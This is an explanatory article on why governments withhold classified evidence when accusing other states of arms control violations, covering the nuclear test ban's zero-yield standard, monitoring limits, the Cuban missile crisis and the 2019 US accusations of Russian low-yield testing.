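# Classified evidence in public accusations of arms control violations

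## Why is evidence of secret nuclear tests so often classified?

A government that accuses another of secretly breaking an arms control commitment often relies on classified intelligence and announces its conclusion without releasing the evidence. It withholds the evidence to protect its sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques it uses to collect intelligence. Publishing the evidence would help prove the violation, but it would also show the accused state how the accuser had been watching. This disclosure dilemma arises over chemical, biological and missile agreements, and lately over allegations of hidden AI training. Nuclear testing is the clearest case because a test can be too small for any public instrument to identify.

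### What the test ban forbids

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, commits each member state never to set off a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" (Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The article gives no minimum size and does not define an explosion. The five nuclear powers inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have adopted what American officials call the zero-yield standard, under which any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction breaks the ban, however little energy it releases. All five still understand the treaty this way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

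When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a subcritical experiment, too few neutrons hit another atom, so the reaction dies out. In a supercritical one, each round of splitting sets off a bigger round, and the energy grows until the material blows itself apart. The term "zero yield" is slightly loose, since a few atoms split in any lump of plutonium. It means that the reaction can't sustain itself.

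The United States runs its permitted subcritical experiments at U1a, an underground laboratory at the Nevada test site, to help keep old warheads reliable. The smallest kind of banned test is the hydronuclear test, in which a device barely goes supercritical. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, defined hydronuclear tests as those yielding less than four pounds of TNT equivalent. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) describes both kinds of experiment. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty.

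Kimball's documents strongly suggest that Russia and China accepted the American reading of the ban, although the Republican appointees to a congressional commission on nuclear strategy argued in 2009 that Russia never had. Stephen Ledogar, the chief US negotiator, testified under oath in 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed themselves to ban even hydronuclear experiments. China's negotiator said in March 1996 that the ban would apply without any threshold, and a Russian deputy foreign minister co-wrote an article in 2017 that described it as covering explosions "whatever the yield". These statements are good evidence of what the governments promised, but it is much harder to establish whether they keep the promise, because an accuser has to show that a chain reaction sustained itself for an instant inside a sealed underground chamber.

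### A treaty without inspectors

According to the CTBTO (2026), the test ban treaty's organisation in Vienna, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it by July 2026. It still has no legal force because it takes effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty, but President Vladimir Putin revoked the ratification in 2023, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

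The gap matters because the treaty's best tools for settling a dispute cannot be used until it enters into force. Osugi's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) lists these as formal consultation between the states concerned, confidence-building measures such as advance notice of large chemical blasts, and on-site inspection, in which an international team would search the area around a suspicious tremor. The organisation rehearses inspections, with a field exercise planned for Namibia in late 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026), but it cannot yet send a team to a real test site. Two governments could still arrange visits between themselves. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the two countries were discussing similar visits to their nuclear laboratories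 in October 2026.

The large nuclear powers observe moratoria, which are voluntary promises not to test. Moscow declared one in October 1991. The United States has not tested since 1992, and China stopped in 1996 after 45 explosions, a count from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In February 2026, China's embassy in Washington repeated that China keeps to its moratorium, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. A moratorium has no inspectors and no agreed procedure for complaints. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) describes long-standing suspicions among the United States, Russia and China that one or more of them has carried out very small, nearly undetectable tests.

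### What the monitoring network can identify

One part of the treaty's verification system, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is already working, with 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Its seismic stations record waves in the ground, its hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and its infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can give direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear. The data go to every state that has signed the treaty. Osugi points out that the treaty leaves it to member states, rather than the organisation, to judge what an event was.

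In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO (2026), said its monitoring network could identify an event as consistent with a nuclear explosion if the yield was about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The stations also detect far weaker events, but a faint signal might come from a nuclear device, a chemical blast or a small earthquake. In June 2020 they recorded two very small tremors in western China on the day of a test that Washington alleged in 2026, and Floyd said that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence.

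Five hundred tonnes is about one-thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so a test of a full-sized weapon would be very hard to hide. But a hydronuclear test at the four-pound limit is more than 250,000 times smaller than that threshold. No plausible improvement to a worldwide seismic network would enable it to detect a test that small.

A tester can also make a larger explosion look small. In an ordinary underground test, the device is buried deep in close contact with rock, which carries much of the shock wave outwards. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large underground chamber, and much less of the energy passes into the walls. The NNSA (2026), which maintains America's nuclear warheads, compares this to the way a stealth aircraft looks smaller on radar. If a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, for example, a 1,000-tonne explosion would look like one of 100 tonnes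 and drop below the threshold. However, according to an NPR explanation published by Michigan Public (2026), the alleged Chinese test of 2020 is extremely unlikely to have been full-scale, even with decoupling, because global monitoring is so good.

On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn what such blasts look like from outside. It surrounded the experiment with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for gases and tracers. In its announcement NNSA boasts repeatedly of unmatched American detection, but it says the experiment was meant to validate models and refine algorithms. Evidently even the United States has more to learn about recognising a decoupled test.

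### What kind of evidence remains

When the IMS cannot identify a test and inspectors cannot visit, any proof has to come from a state's own intelligence. Part of this comes from national technical means, which are monitoring tools that a state runs itself, such as satellites and sensors. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center looks for nuclear explosions; it features in *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts from the blog Arms Control Wonk. The US government told Congress in 2017 that IMS data were an important supplement to these national tools, which suggests that it regards the national tools as the main instrument. Intelligence also comes from intercepted communications and human informants.

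A satellite can photograph trucks, cables and fresh tunnelling at a test site. But Kimball notes that the United States and Russia both carry out permitted subcritical experiments in underground chambers at their old test sites. Preparations for a banned test may look much the same from above. To tell the two apart, an analyst would want evidence from much closer to the experiment, such as a reading from a well-placed sensor, a message that mentions the yield, or the word of someone who worked on it.

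Evidence that would convince an outsider is also the easiest to trace to its source. If the accuser quotes a message, the accused learns which channel is unsafe. A document points to the few people who had access to it. A sensor reading can reveal roughly where the sensor is and how weak a signal it can detect, and a tester who knows this can make the next test smaller or deeper. So for a very small test, a government is likely to be most reluctant to publish the evidence that would be convincing.

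### From secret finding to public charge

The United States usually makes such accusations in the State Department's annual compliance report, which the law requires the president to send to Congress. The 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, describes how the report is prepared. Intelligence agencies supply the underlying facts. The State Department's arms control bureau adds what it has learned from diplomacy, open sources and the accused country, and compares all of this with the exact wording of the obligation. The Director of National Intelligence must then concur with the report, and the department also consults the secretaries of defence and energy and the country's top military officer.

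The public gets the unclassified version of the US Compliance Report. Some findings and concerns may appear only in annexes marked SECRET or TOP SECRET. In the April 2025 edition, the chapter on nuclear testing moratoria is two short paragraphs long. It identifies no new issues "for the unclassified Compliance Report", says that Washington remains concerned about China and Russia, and refers readers to earlier years' reports.

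The wording of a finding depends on whether the commitment is legally binding and on whether the government has made up its mind:

| | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The government has reached a determination | Violation, or non-compliance | Non-adherence |
| Factual or legal uncertainty remains | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |

A moratorium is a political commitment, so a secret test that breaks one counts as non-adherence. The same test can also raise a compliance question under a binding treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in force between the United States and Russia, caps underground tests at 150 kilotons and requires notification. The State Department lists Russia's alleged small tests as a compliance concern under that treaty because Russia gave no notice of them.

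Readers often miss the difference between a finding and a concern. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reported that the edition covering 2020 stated outright that Russia had conducted experiments that "created nuclear yield". The summary of the previous edition had only raised concerns about China. Some news reports nevertheless said Washington had concluded that China was testing, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that it had not.

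A government can also make an accusation in a speech, which has no standard categories or fixed timetable. The 2026 accusation against China came in a speech, and TWZ noted that the compliance report from ten months earlier had not mentioned such a test.

### "Probably" and the legal verdict

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, equates "probably" with a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent, so an analyst who uses the word allows for a 20 to 45 per cent chance of being wrong. Analysts separately grade their confidence as low, moderate or high, according to how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst may have high confidence that something is merely likely because several independent sources agree, or think something almost certain but have low confidence because the judgement rests on one informant. Under the directive, analysts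 should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

Governments often publish a judgement without saying how confident they are in it. In its June 2019 statement on Russian testing, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, gave no confidence level and did not make clear whether other agencies had joined in the assessment, as Kimball complained.

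A finding of violation requires more than a confident judgement about the facts. Two analysts can agree on exactly what happened in a tunnel but disagree about whether the commitment forbids it, which is a question for lawyers and diplomats. The answer matters because a violation can entitle other states to legal remedies. The U.S. Department of State separates the two kinds of statement in its chapter on biological weapons. It writes that North Korea "probably" can spread biological agents with sprayers and poison pens, but does not use that word in its finding that North Korea is in violation of the treaty.

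If an intelligence agency declared a violation itself, it would be making a legal and political decision that belongs to the State Department, and outsiders might wonder whether policy had shaped its reading of the facts. The usual order was reversed in 2019, when the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a May speech that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In August, the compliance report repeated the agency's follow-up statement.

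## What does a government gain and lose by showing its evidence?

If a government can convince other states that a rival is cheating, they may help punish the rival or press it to stop, and others considering cheating may reconsider. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call these gains incrimination benefits. They studied how governments handle secret information about broken rules in war crimes cases, nuclear proliferation, trade and foreign investment, and they describe the same obstacle in all four fields. Once the information is public, others can use it to change what they do in ways that harm the accuser. This harm is called the adaptation cost.

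A government faces a disclosure dilemma only if publishing its evidence would both help and harm it. It can publish if doing so would cause no harm, and keep quiet if it has nothing to gain. For instance, it seldom wants to incriminate itself or an ally, and it has no interest in helping to enforce a rule it wants to fail.

A government may lose little or nothing by showing its evidence. The evidence may be too old to reveal much. The accused may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear facilities but lack the money to move them underground. Or it may already know how the evidence was collected, or be about to find out through a leak, so secrecy would protect very little.

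The theory applies to violations that only one or a few states have seen, because a violation nobody has seen can't be disclosed and one everybody has seen doesn't need to be. Carnegie and Carson treat the two conditions as yes-or-no questions, but in practice governments have to weigh how much they would gain and lose. A government can face a real dilemma and still publish because the gain is larger than the loss.

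### What each kind of evidence costs

If publishing a transcript of a phone call leads the target to switch channels, as Carnegie and Carson warn it can, the accuser loses everything it would have heard on the old channel, including information unrelated to arms control. If the evidence came from a human source, the accused may expel, imprison or kill the informant, which would presumably deter other potential informants.

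The accused learns from a published satellite image that someone is watching a particular site, and can then move the equipment or cover it up. But the satellite keeps operating, so an image is probably the least damaging of the three to publish, although a very sharp one also reveals how good the camera is.

If a government publishes pictures of one country's hidden nuclear site, other countries with something to hide may adapt too by putting their own sites underground. Adaptation can also ruin the case the evidence was meant to support. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany's release of drone photographs alerted Serbian leaders, who were able to go back to the mass graves and scatter the remains.

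### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba in about six minutes and took 928 photographs. By the next evening, interpreters were confident that the photographs showed Soviet missiles. For a week the US government told almost nobody, because it did not want the Soviet government to know what it had found. President Kennedy decided to announce a naval quarantine of the island in a speech on 22 October, and the outcome would depend partly on whether America's allies supported him. On the day of the speech, envoys took the photographs to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers who showed the photographs abroad, describes how the agency did it in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972).

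The photographs persuaded people less than one might expect. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at them for a few seconds and said that the president's conviction was good enough for him. President de Gaulle told the American envoy, former secretary of state Dean Acheson, that he needed no such evidence, since Kennedy would hardly have sent a man of Acheson's standing to misinform him. But almost the whole British press doubted the claim the next morning, and some papers brought up the coming election and past failures of American intelligence. In Paris, André Fontaine of *Le Monde* wrote that the American services sometimes made mistakes.

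A CIA (1962) memorandum records that on 23 October the agency's director had to decide about disclosing photographs, and that he sent staff to New York to help Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations. So the official with perhaps the most reason to protect the agency's methods had to decide how much of them to reveal. That evening the American embassy in London gave pictures to the newspapers and both British television networks.

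According to Carnegie and Carson, publicity greatly increased Kennedy's support at home. It also showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge not to place offensive weapons in the Americas, which encouraged other governments to join in pressing the Soviets to withdraw them.

In a draft of their book, Carnegie and Carson quote two internal CIA memoranda from March 1963 about the damage done by the public disclosures. According to the first, dated 13 March, the United States had been goaded into revealing how it collected and analysed intelligence and how it used the results to make policy, so "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". On 29 March the director circulated a damage assessment and wrote that the disclosures had impaired America's ability to collect intelligence.

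In an intelligence estimate from that June, published in the Office of the Historian's *Situation and Prospects in Cuba* (1963), American analysts warned that Moscow now knew far more about US sources and methods in Cuba. If it tried to bring missiles back, it could hide them better during shipment and deployment and avoid many of the signs analysts looked for, so the chance of catching it might be lower than in 1962. But the analysts thought a second attempt unlikely, partly because American planes were still flying over the island and Moscow could not be sure of evading them. They did not say how the Soviets had acquired their knowledge, so the published photographs may account for only part of it.

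The disclosure therefore did real damage, but the most important method survived. Circumstances favoured publication, because the benefit was enormous and the Cubans already knew about the overflights, which Fidel Castro had complained about in a speech. The case for publication is much weaker for a suspected nuclear test with a yield of a few pounds, because the stakes are lower and the evidence may depend on a source that the accused knows nothing about.

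### Why not publish only the conclusion?

An accuser can compromise with a scrubbed disclosure, announcing its conclusion, perhaps with a few selected facts, and removing whatever would reveal the source. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, for practical and political reasons.

Evidence is often unusable without its sensitive details. A prosecutor cannot indict a general based on a summary alone. If a government tells peacekeepers only that someone has broken a ceasefire, they can't check the claim or work out where to look for more evidence. Similarly, seismologists told only that a country had carried out a nuclear test would need at least a date and a place before they could search their own records.

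Withholding details makes an accusation politically harder to trust. An accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so people suspect bias, and the missing details could overcome that suspicion. Carnegie and Carson cite the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks a recipient who knows nothing about the source can reasonably suspect manipulation.

Cuba fits this argument poorly because the public saw heavily edited pictures. Washington had the locations removed from the pictures used in London and did not allow its officials to say how many sites there were. In Paris, Kent himself cut off the headings and orientation maps. An embassy employee then taped four of the prints to the floor and photographed them for the French newspapers. Kent admits that even the best originals meant almost nothing to anyone but a trained interpreter, and he doubted whether even an expert could have made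 sense of the blurred newspaper versions. People still believed the story. Kent, who was judging his own agency's work, concedes that nobody can know how many had private doubts, but he saw no political effect from those doubts.

This may be partly because the scrubbing removed the harmful details but still left evidence for people to see. Audiences also didn't have to rely only on the word of the United States. Fontaine told Kent that he was prepared to believe him because Castro himself had complained about American planes over Cuba. When Fontaine conceded in print that the missiles were there, he added that the British government and press believed the photographs. So a scrubbed disclosure can work if the accuser has a good reputation and others back up part of its account. This is harder for a very small nuclear test, because the details that would convince people tend to be the ones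 that reveal secrets.

### Why telling allies is often not enough

An accuser could instead show all its evidence to only a few close allies, which may be enough if it needs only their help. But Carnegie and Carson point out that an accuser usually has to persuade many more governments than it trusts with raw intelligence. Their example is the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities. The United States might show an intercept to Britain and Australia, but it might also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. A country whose vote it needs may be a third state, meaning one that is not the accuser, its ally, or the accused.

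A government may show its evidence to some allies and not to others. In October 1962 four leaders saw the photographs in private. When Kent and Acheson briefed NATO's council in Paris that night, Kent had instructions not to show any photographs, so he passed round an unclassified map of the cities within range of the missiles. The council members asked nothing about sources and gave no sign of doubt, but they were allies of the accuser, and a state outside the alliance would have less reason to accept the claim without question.

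Carnegie and Carson conclude that governments with sensitive evidence most often say nothing, unless an international body has a confidentiality system that can protect it.

### The fear that others will follow

A government might stay silent even when it has no source to protect. Carnegie and Carson argue in their 2018 article *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that publicity can damage the rule it is supposed to defend. One danger is what they call pessimism. Many people obey a rule partly because they think nearly everyone else does. If states learn that violations are common, they may conclude that breaking the rule would do little harm to their reputation. The other danger is that a country that learns its neighbour is building a bomb may feel threatened and want one too, even if it still thinks well of the rule.

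The article models this as a game between an enforcer, a potential violator and a bystander. Only the enforcer can see whether the violator has broken the rule. If the violator has, the enforcer either reveals the violation or hides it. If the enforcer reveals it, the violator can stop and escape punishment, or continue and accept punishment. The bystander then decides whether to break the rule too. If the enforcer has said nothing, the bystander has to guess what the violator did.

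Let V(n) be the value to the enforcer when n of the other two states obey the rule, and let s be the small loss a state incurs by hiding a violation.

- If revelation would make the violator back down, the bystander has no reason to break the rule. The enforcer gets V(2), its best result, so it reveals.
- If the violator would carry on but the bystander would obey regardless, revelation yields V(1) and concealment yields V(1) − s. The enforcer still reveals.
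- If the violator would carry on and the news would lead the bystander to break the rule too, revelation yields only V(0), while concealment yields V(1) − s. The enforcer hides the violation, provided that s is small enough.

For concealment to help the enforcer, there must also be a bystander state that will comply with the agreement as long as it doesn't learn of the violation. If that state already distrusts the violator enough to arm itself, the enforcer gains nothing by keeping quiet.

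Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 cases of secret nuclear weapons work after 1967, counting Iraq twice. They used declassified American documents to judge whether officials expected the country to give way and whether they expected others to copy it. The table shows the model's prediction for each combination of these expectations, along with the matching cases.

| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
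|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others follow | Publicise: Algeria, Libya | Publicise: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others follow | Publicise: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, South Korea, Taiwan | Conceal: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

By their coding, the United States did what the model predicts every time, hiding five programmes and publicising eight.

Israel is the clearest example of concealment. By 1969 the US government had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries able to build a bomb would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon and Golda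 Meir, the Israeli prime minister, agreed that September to keep the weapons secret. Many governments suspected the truth, and *The New York Times* reported it in 1970. The administration had expected leaks and hoped only that enough doubt would remain to stop others from reacting.

American officials did not think they could stop Brazil either, but they publicised its programme. Argentina was the country most likely to follow Brazil, and the two had been talking for years about keeping their nuclear work peaceful. A South Korean bomb might have alarmed Japan and led the Soviet Union or China to give North Korea nuclear support, but South Korea depended on American loans, arms and protection. American officials threatened to withhold these, spoke quietly to countries that might sell South Korea nuclear technology, and leaked to the press. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December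 1976.

The argument is hard to dismiss because officials gave these reasons in papers they did not expect the public to read. The simpler explanation that Washington was just shielding its friends does not easily explain why it hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies. Nor does a wish to avoid looking powerless fit with its speaking publicly about Brazil and Argentina.

Still, a perfect score in 13 cases deserves some suspicion, because the same two scholars wrote the theory and judged how each case fitted it. They concede that other motives could also explain American silence about Pakistan. They also count private talks with other governments and authorised leaks as "publicity", so the South Korean case qualifies although Washington avoided openly criticising its ally. The study is therefore good evidence about when the United States wanted others to know of a violation,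 but much weaker evidence about when a government will publish its proof.

Hiding violations also does long-term harm. If states know that the enforcer sometimes hides them, they may begin to suspect violations that never happened, and some may arm themselves in response. The enforcer can't credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to break the promise as soon as it finds a violation it cannot reverse.

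### Other reasons to speak or stay silent

The game in the article leaves out sources and methods, since it assumes that revealing a violation does not in itself harm the enforcer. So Carnegie and Carson have given two separate explanations for silence, which look the same from outside because a government protecting an informant and one afraid of starting an arms race will both decline to comment.

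Secret nuclear testing doesn't fit the second explanation well. A large nuclear power is hard to punish, and news that one has tested could easily encourage others to test too. An enforcer that wanted to preserve the test ban should therefore keep quiet. Yet the United States publicly accused Russia in 2019 and China in 2026. Perhaps it expected pressure to work, or thought that no other country would test in response. But the model also assumes that the enforcer wants everyone to obey the rule. A government that wanted to escape the rule itself might welcome news of a violation as an excuse to do so.

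Domestic politics can also outweigh everything else. To keep their theory simple, Carnegie and Carson leave out both domestic politics and the use of secret evidence as leverage in private talks. They accept that a leader who can win support at home by publishing may not feel much of a dilemma. In October 1962, the British newspapers that mentioned an election evidently suspected this motive. They were wrong about the missiles, but it was fair to ask whether the election played a part.

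Governments also keep secrets for reasons other than protecting intelligence. The United States published a great deal during the missile crisis, but it hid part of the bargain that ended it. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, calls the Turkey agreement the administration's most sensitive secret of the crisis.

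The most serious limit of both theories is that they assume the accusing government knows a violation has taken place. In the game, it cannot accuse an innocent state. A real accuser may be mistaken, or may have only one doubtful report and a strong suspicion. It then has a strong reason to say that its evidence is too sensitive to publish, because publishing it would show how weak it is. Carnegie and Carson describe the same problem in a trade dispute, though there the accused state was the one withholding information. The European Union complained about South Korean shipbuilding, and South Korea refused to hand over its cost data, which it said would help its competitors. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a commercial secret or hiding a violation.

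Historians can sometimes settle such questions from the archives, but the American documents on Israel's bomb took decades to become public. A government that has to respond to a new accusation cannot wait that long.

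## What did the United States say about Russian tests in 2019?

In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said publicly that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. American officials had been making accusations about Soviet and Russian testing since the 1980s. Two of these turned out to be wrong. For the later ones, the government published no evidence that an outsider could check.

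### Earlier accusations

In the 1980s the dispute was about large explosions. The Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) traces this accusation through the compliance reports of 1984, 1985 and 1988. The treaty was not yet in force, and according to Arms Control Wonk it was stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

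The evidence was seismic. Analysts estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its shock waves, but they have to assume how well the rock carries those waves, and a wrong assumption makes the estimate wrong. Seismologists outside the government could record the same explosions and dispute the official estimates. The two governments settled the question through joint verification experiments, in which each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Ford writes that this work showed the Soviets "had not been cheating". As an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, he had no motive to excuse them, and most of his paper lists Moscow's violations.

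On 16 August 1997 seismometers registered a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its test site. Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear treaty programmes, said it had "explosive characteristics". The National Interest's *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?* quotes his remark as part of the case that Russia has been cheating for decades. There had also been unusual activity at the site. But Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center in Washington, recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *The CTBT Takes Another Hit* (2019) that analysts later attributed the tremor to a small earthquake nearby. The tremor and the activity had each made the other look more suspicious. The mistake was discovered because the tremor had left a record that seismologists could re-examine.

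After that, the public had much less evidence to assess. In 2002 *The New York Times* reported that the George W. Bush administration had briefed Congress on intelligence that Russia was preparing to test. The claim concerned only preparations, and readers had only the newspaper's account of the briefing. According to Kimball, officials were also discussing whether Bush should renounce the American signature on the CTBT. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, was the main advocate of renouncing it.

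The 2009 report of the congressional commission on nuclear strategy contained the sentence "Apparently Russia and possibly China are conducting low yield tests." The National Interest attributes this to the whole commission. But Kimball points out that only the Republican appointees, relying on earlier intelligence assessments, argued that Russia was cheating, and that the Democratic appointees did not endorse their section. All the members agreed that the United States should seek a clear understanding of which tests the treaty bans.

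The State Department's public reports did not support the Republican members. In the 2010 edition, the department found no indication that any nuclear power had broken its moratorium. Ford notes that the reports from 2014 to 2018 mentioned the moratoria without saying whether anyone was keeping them, although the last two referred to further information in classified versions. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, the department's top arms control official, told a House committee that North Korea was the only state whose tests had produced a nuclear yield "within this century". *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* (Kimball, 2019) adds that the version of the compliance report released in April 2019, the month before Ashley spoke, did not charge Russia with violating the test ban.

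### What officials claimed on 29 May

Ashley spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. According to the transcript, Heinrichs's *The Arms Control Landscape ft. DIA Lt. Gen. Robert P. Ashley, Jr*, he said in his prepared speech that the United States believed Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in the way the zero-yield standard requires. He added that Russia's "testing activities" would help it improve its weapons.

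Some of the awkward phrasing was probably professional habit. Ashley had explained a few minutes earlier that intelligence agencies avoid the word "compliance". Even so, the claim was fairly clear: Russia was probably still carrying out forbidden tests.

The accusation became less clear when people asked about it. Rebeccah Heinrichs, the event's host, invited Ashley to say more. He replied that he couldn't go into details, but that Russia had set up its facilities so that they could operate beyond zero yield. Michael Gordon of *The Wall Street Journal* noticed that being able to test was different from testing, and asked whether Ashley thought the Russians were "actually doing it". Ashley answered only that he believed they had the capability. Gordon then asked whether the explosions were equivalent to a few pounds of TNT or something larger, and Ashley said he couldn't quantify that.

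Being able to break the ban means very little, because a chamber built for permitted subcritical experiments could presumably also hold a slightly supercritical one, and the United States has such chambers too. Ashley may have retreated because officials had cleared one carefully worded sentence for release and he was afraid of giving away more, or because the intelligence supported only the weaker claim. After the speech, a senior intelligence official told *Time* that the agencies agreed Russia was assembling the necessary facilities but had reached no consensus that it had tested. The official added that the DIA tends to take the worst-case view, as it had on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The report appears in the Carnegie Endowment's news digest *Russia Has Restarted Low-Yield Nuclear Tests, U.S. Believes* (2019).

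After a short break, three other officials strengthened the accusation again. Tim Morrison, who handled weapons of mass destruction at the National Security Council, said Russia had acted to improve its nuclear weapons in ways that contradicted its own statements about what the treaty forbids. A reporter asked Thomas DiNanno of the State Department whether Russia had carried out such tests or was merely able to. DiNanno replied that the Russians were "probably engaged in that sort of testing". When Gordon pressed once more, Morrison said that the American assessment concerned "actions - not preparations, actions". After a follow-up question that is inaudible on the recording, Morrison joked that he didn't look good in stripes, meaning a prison uniform, and said he would stay away from classified information.

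### The written versions

On 13 June the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) answered the press's questions in *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley’s Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019), which has one sentence on Russia, one on China and one on both. The agency wrote that the US government, including its intelligence agencies, had assessed that Russia had carried out tests that "created nuclear yield".

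This version dropped the word "probably". It also put the tests in the past, so the agency was no longer claiming that Russia was still testing. Krepon took the new wording to mean that all the intelligence agencies agreed, whereas Kimball thought it left open whether they had made the assessment jointly. The wording favours Krepon's reading, but some agencies could still have dissented or had little confidence in the judgement.

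The phrase "created nuclear yield" does not by itself mean that a self-sustaining chain reaction occurred, because some atoms split even in a permitted subcritical experiment. The statement describes the actions as inconsistent with the commitments of "the United States, the United Kingdom, and France", and does not accuse Russia of breaking a commitment of its own. Whether Russia had made the same commitment was in dispute.

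The State Department released its full compliance report on 22 August. According to *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (Bugos, 2019), the report repeated the DIA's sentence and added that between 1995 and 2018 Russia "probably conducted nuclear weapons-related tests" at Novaya Zemlya. The word "probably" seems odd, because a government that is sure Russia's tests created yield should also be sure that Russia conducted weapons-related tests. Perhaps the drafters were confident that the tests happened but less confident about where. The department also wrote that the tests could raise concerns under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty "depending on the nature of these tests", a passage quoted in Sputnik's *State Dept. Claims Russia May Have Conducted Nuclear Weapons-Related Tests* (2019). The department kept further information classified.

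| Statement in 2019 | What it claimed | Stated certainty | Time and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley's speech, 29 May | Russia is not keeping to zero yield | "Probably" | Ongoing; no place |
| Ashley's answers, 29 May | Russia's facilities can exceed zero yield | Belief | Novaya Zemlya, named by the questioner |
| Morrison, 29 May | Russia has acted contrary to its own statements | A "very clear" assessment | None |
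| DiNanno, 29 May | Russia is engaged in such testing | "Probably" | None |
| DIA, 13 June | Russia has conducted tests that created yield | "Assessed" | In the past; no place |
| State Department, 22 August | The DIA's claim, plus weapons-related tests | "Assessed" and "probably" | 1995–2018, Novaya Zemlya |

None of these officials gave the date of any test, the number of tests, a yield, the method of detection or a level of confidence. Without a date, seismologists cannot check the claim, because they would have to search 24 years of records for an unspecified tremor.

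### Did Russia accept a ban on every yield?

Part of Ashley's case was also legal. Kimball, who was in the audience, asked whether he was accusing Russia of a violation or of having the means to commit one. Ashley replied that Russia had not affirmed "the language of zero yield". Kimball then asked if he knew about a 2017 article in which Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had described the treaty as banning explosions of any size, but Ashley had not read it.

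Heinrichs then said that this almost didn't matter. She reasoned that if the DIA had assessed that Russia was acting inconsistently with zero yield, Russia evidently did not share the American understanding. The Heritage Foundation's *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear-Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* (2019) drew the same conclusion that day. This argument is circular when combined with Ashley's, because he treated Russia's failure to affirm the standard as a reason for concern about its testing, while Heinrichs and Heritage treated the alleged testing as proof that Russia rejected the standard. Testing would not prove that anyway, since a country can understand a rule and still break it.

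There is plenty of evidence that Russia accepted the standard, besides the negotiators' statements from the 1990s. Kimball cites Russian officials who made clear during ratification in 2000 that the treaty bans hydronuclear experiments. In 2009 President Dmitry Medvedev said that under the ban Russia could use only computer simulations to check its weapons. The State Department itself said in 2011 fact sheets that all parties had understood the treaty as zero-yield when it opened for signature, and that "no threshold" and "regardless of the power", which some governments prefer to say, mean the same thing.

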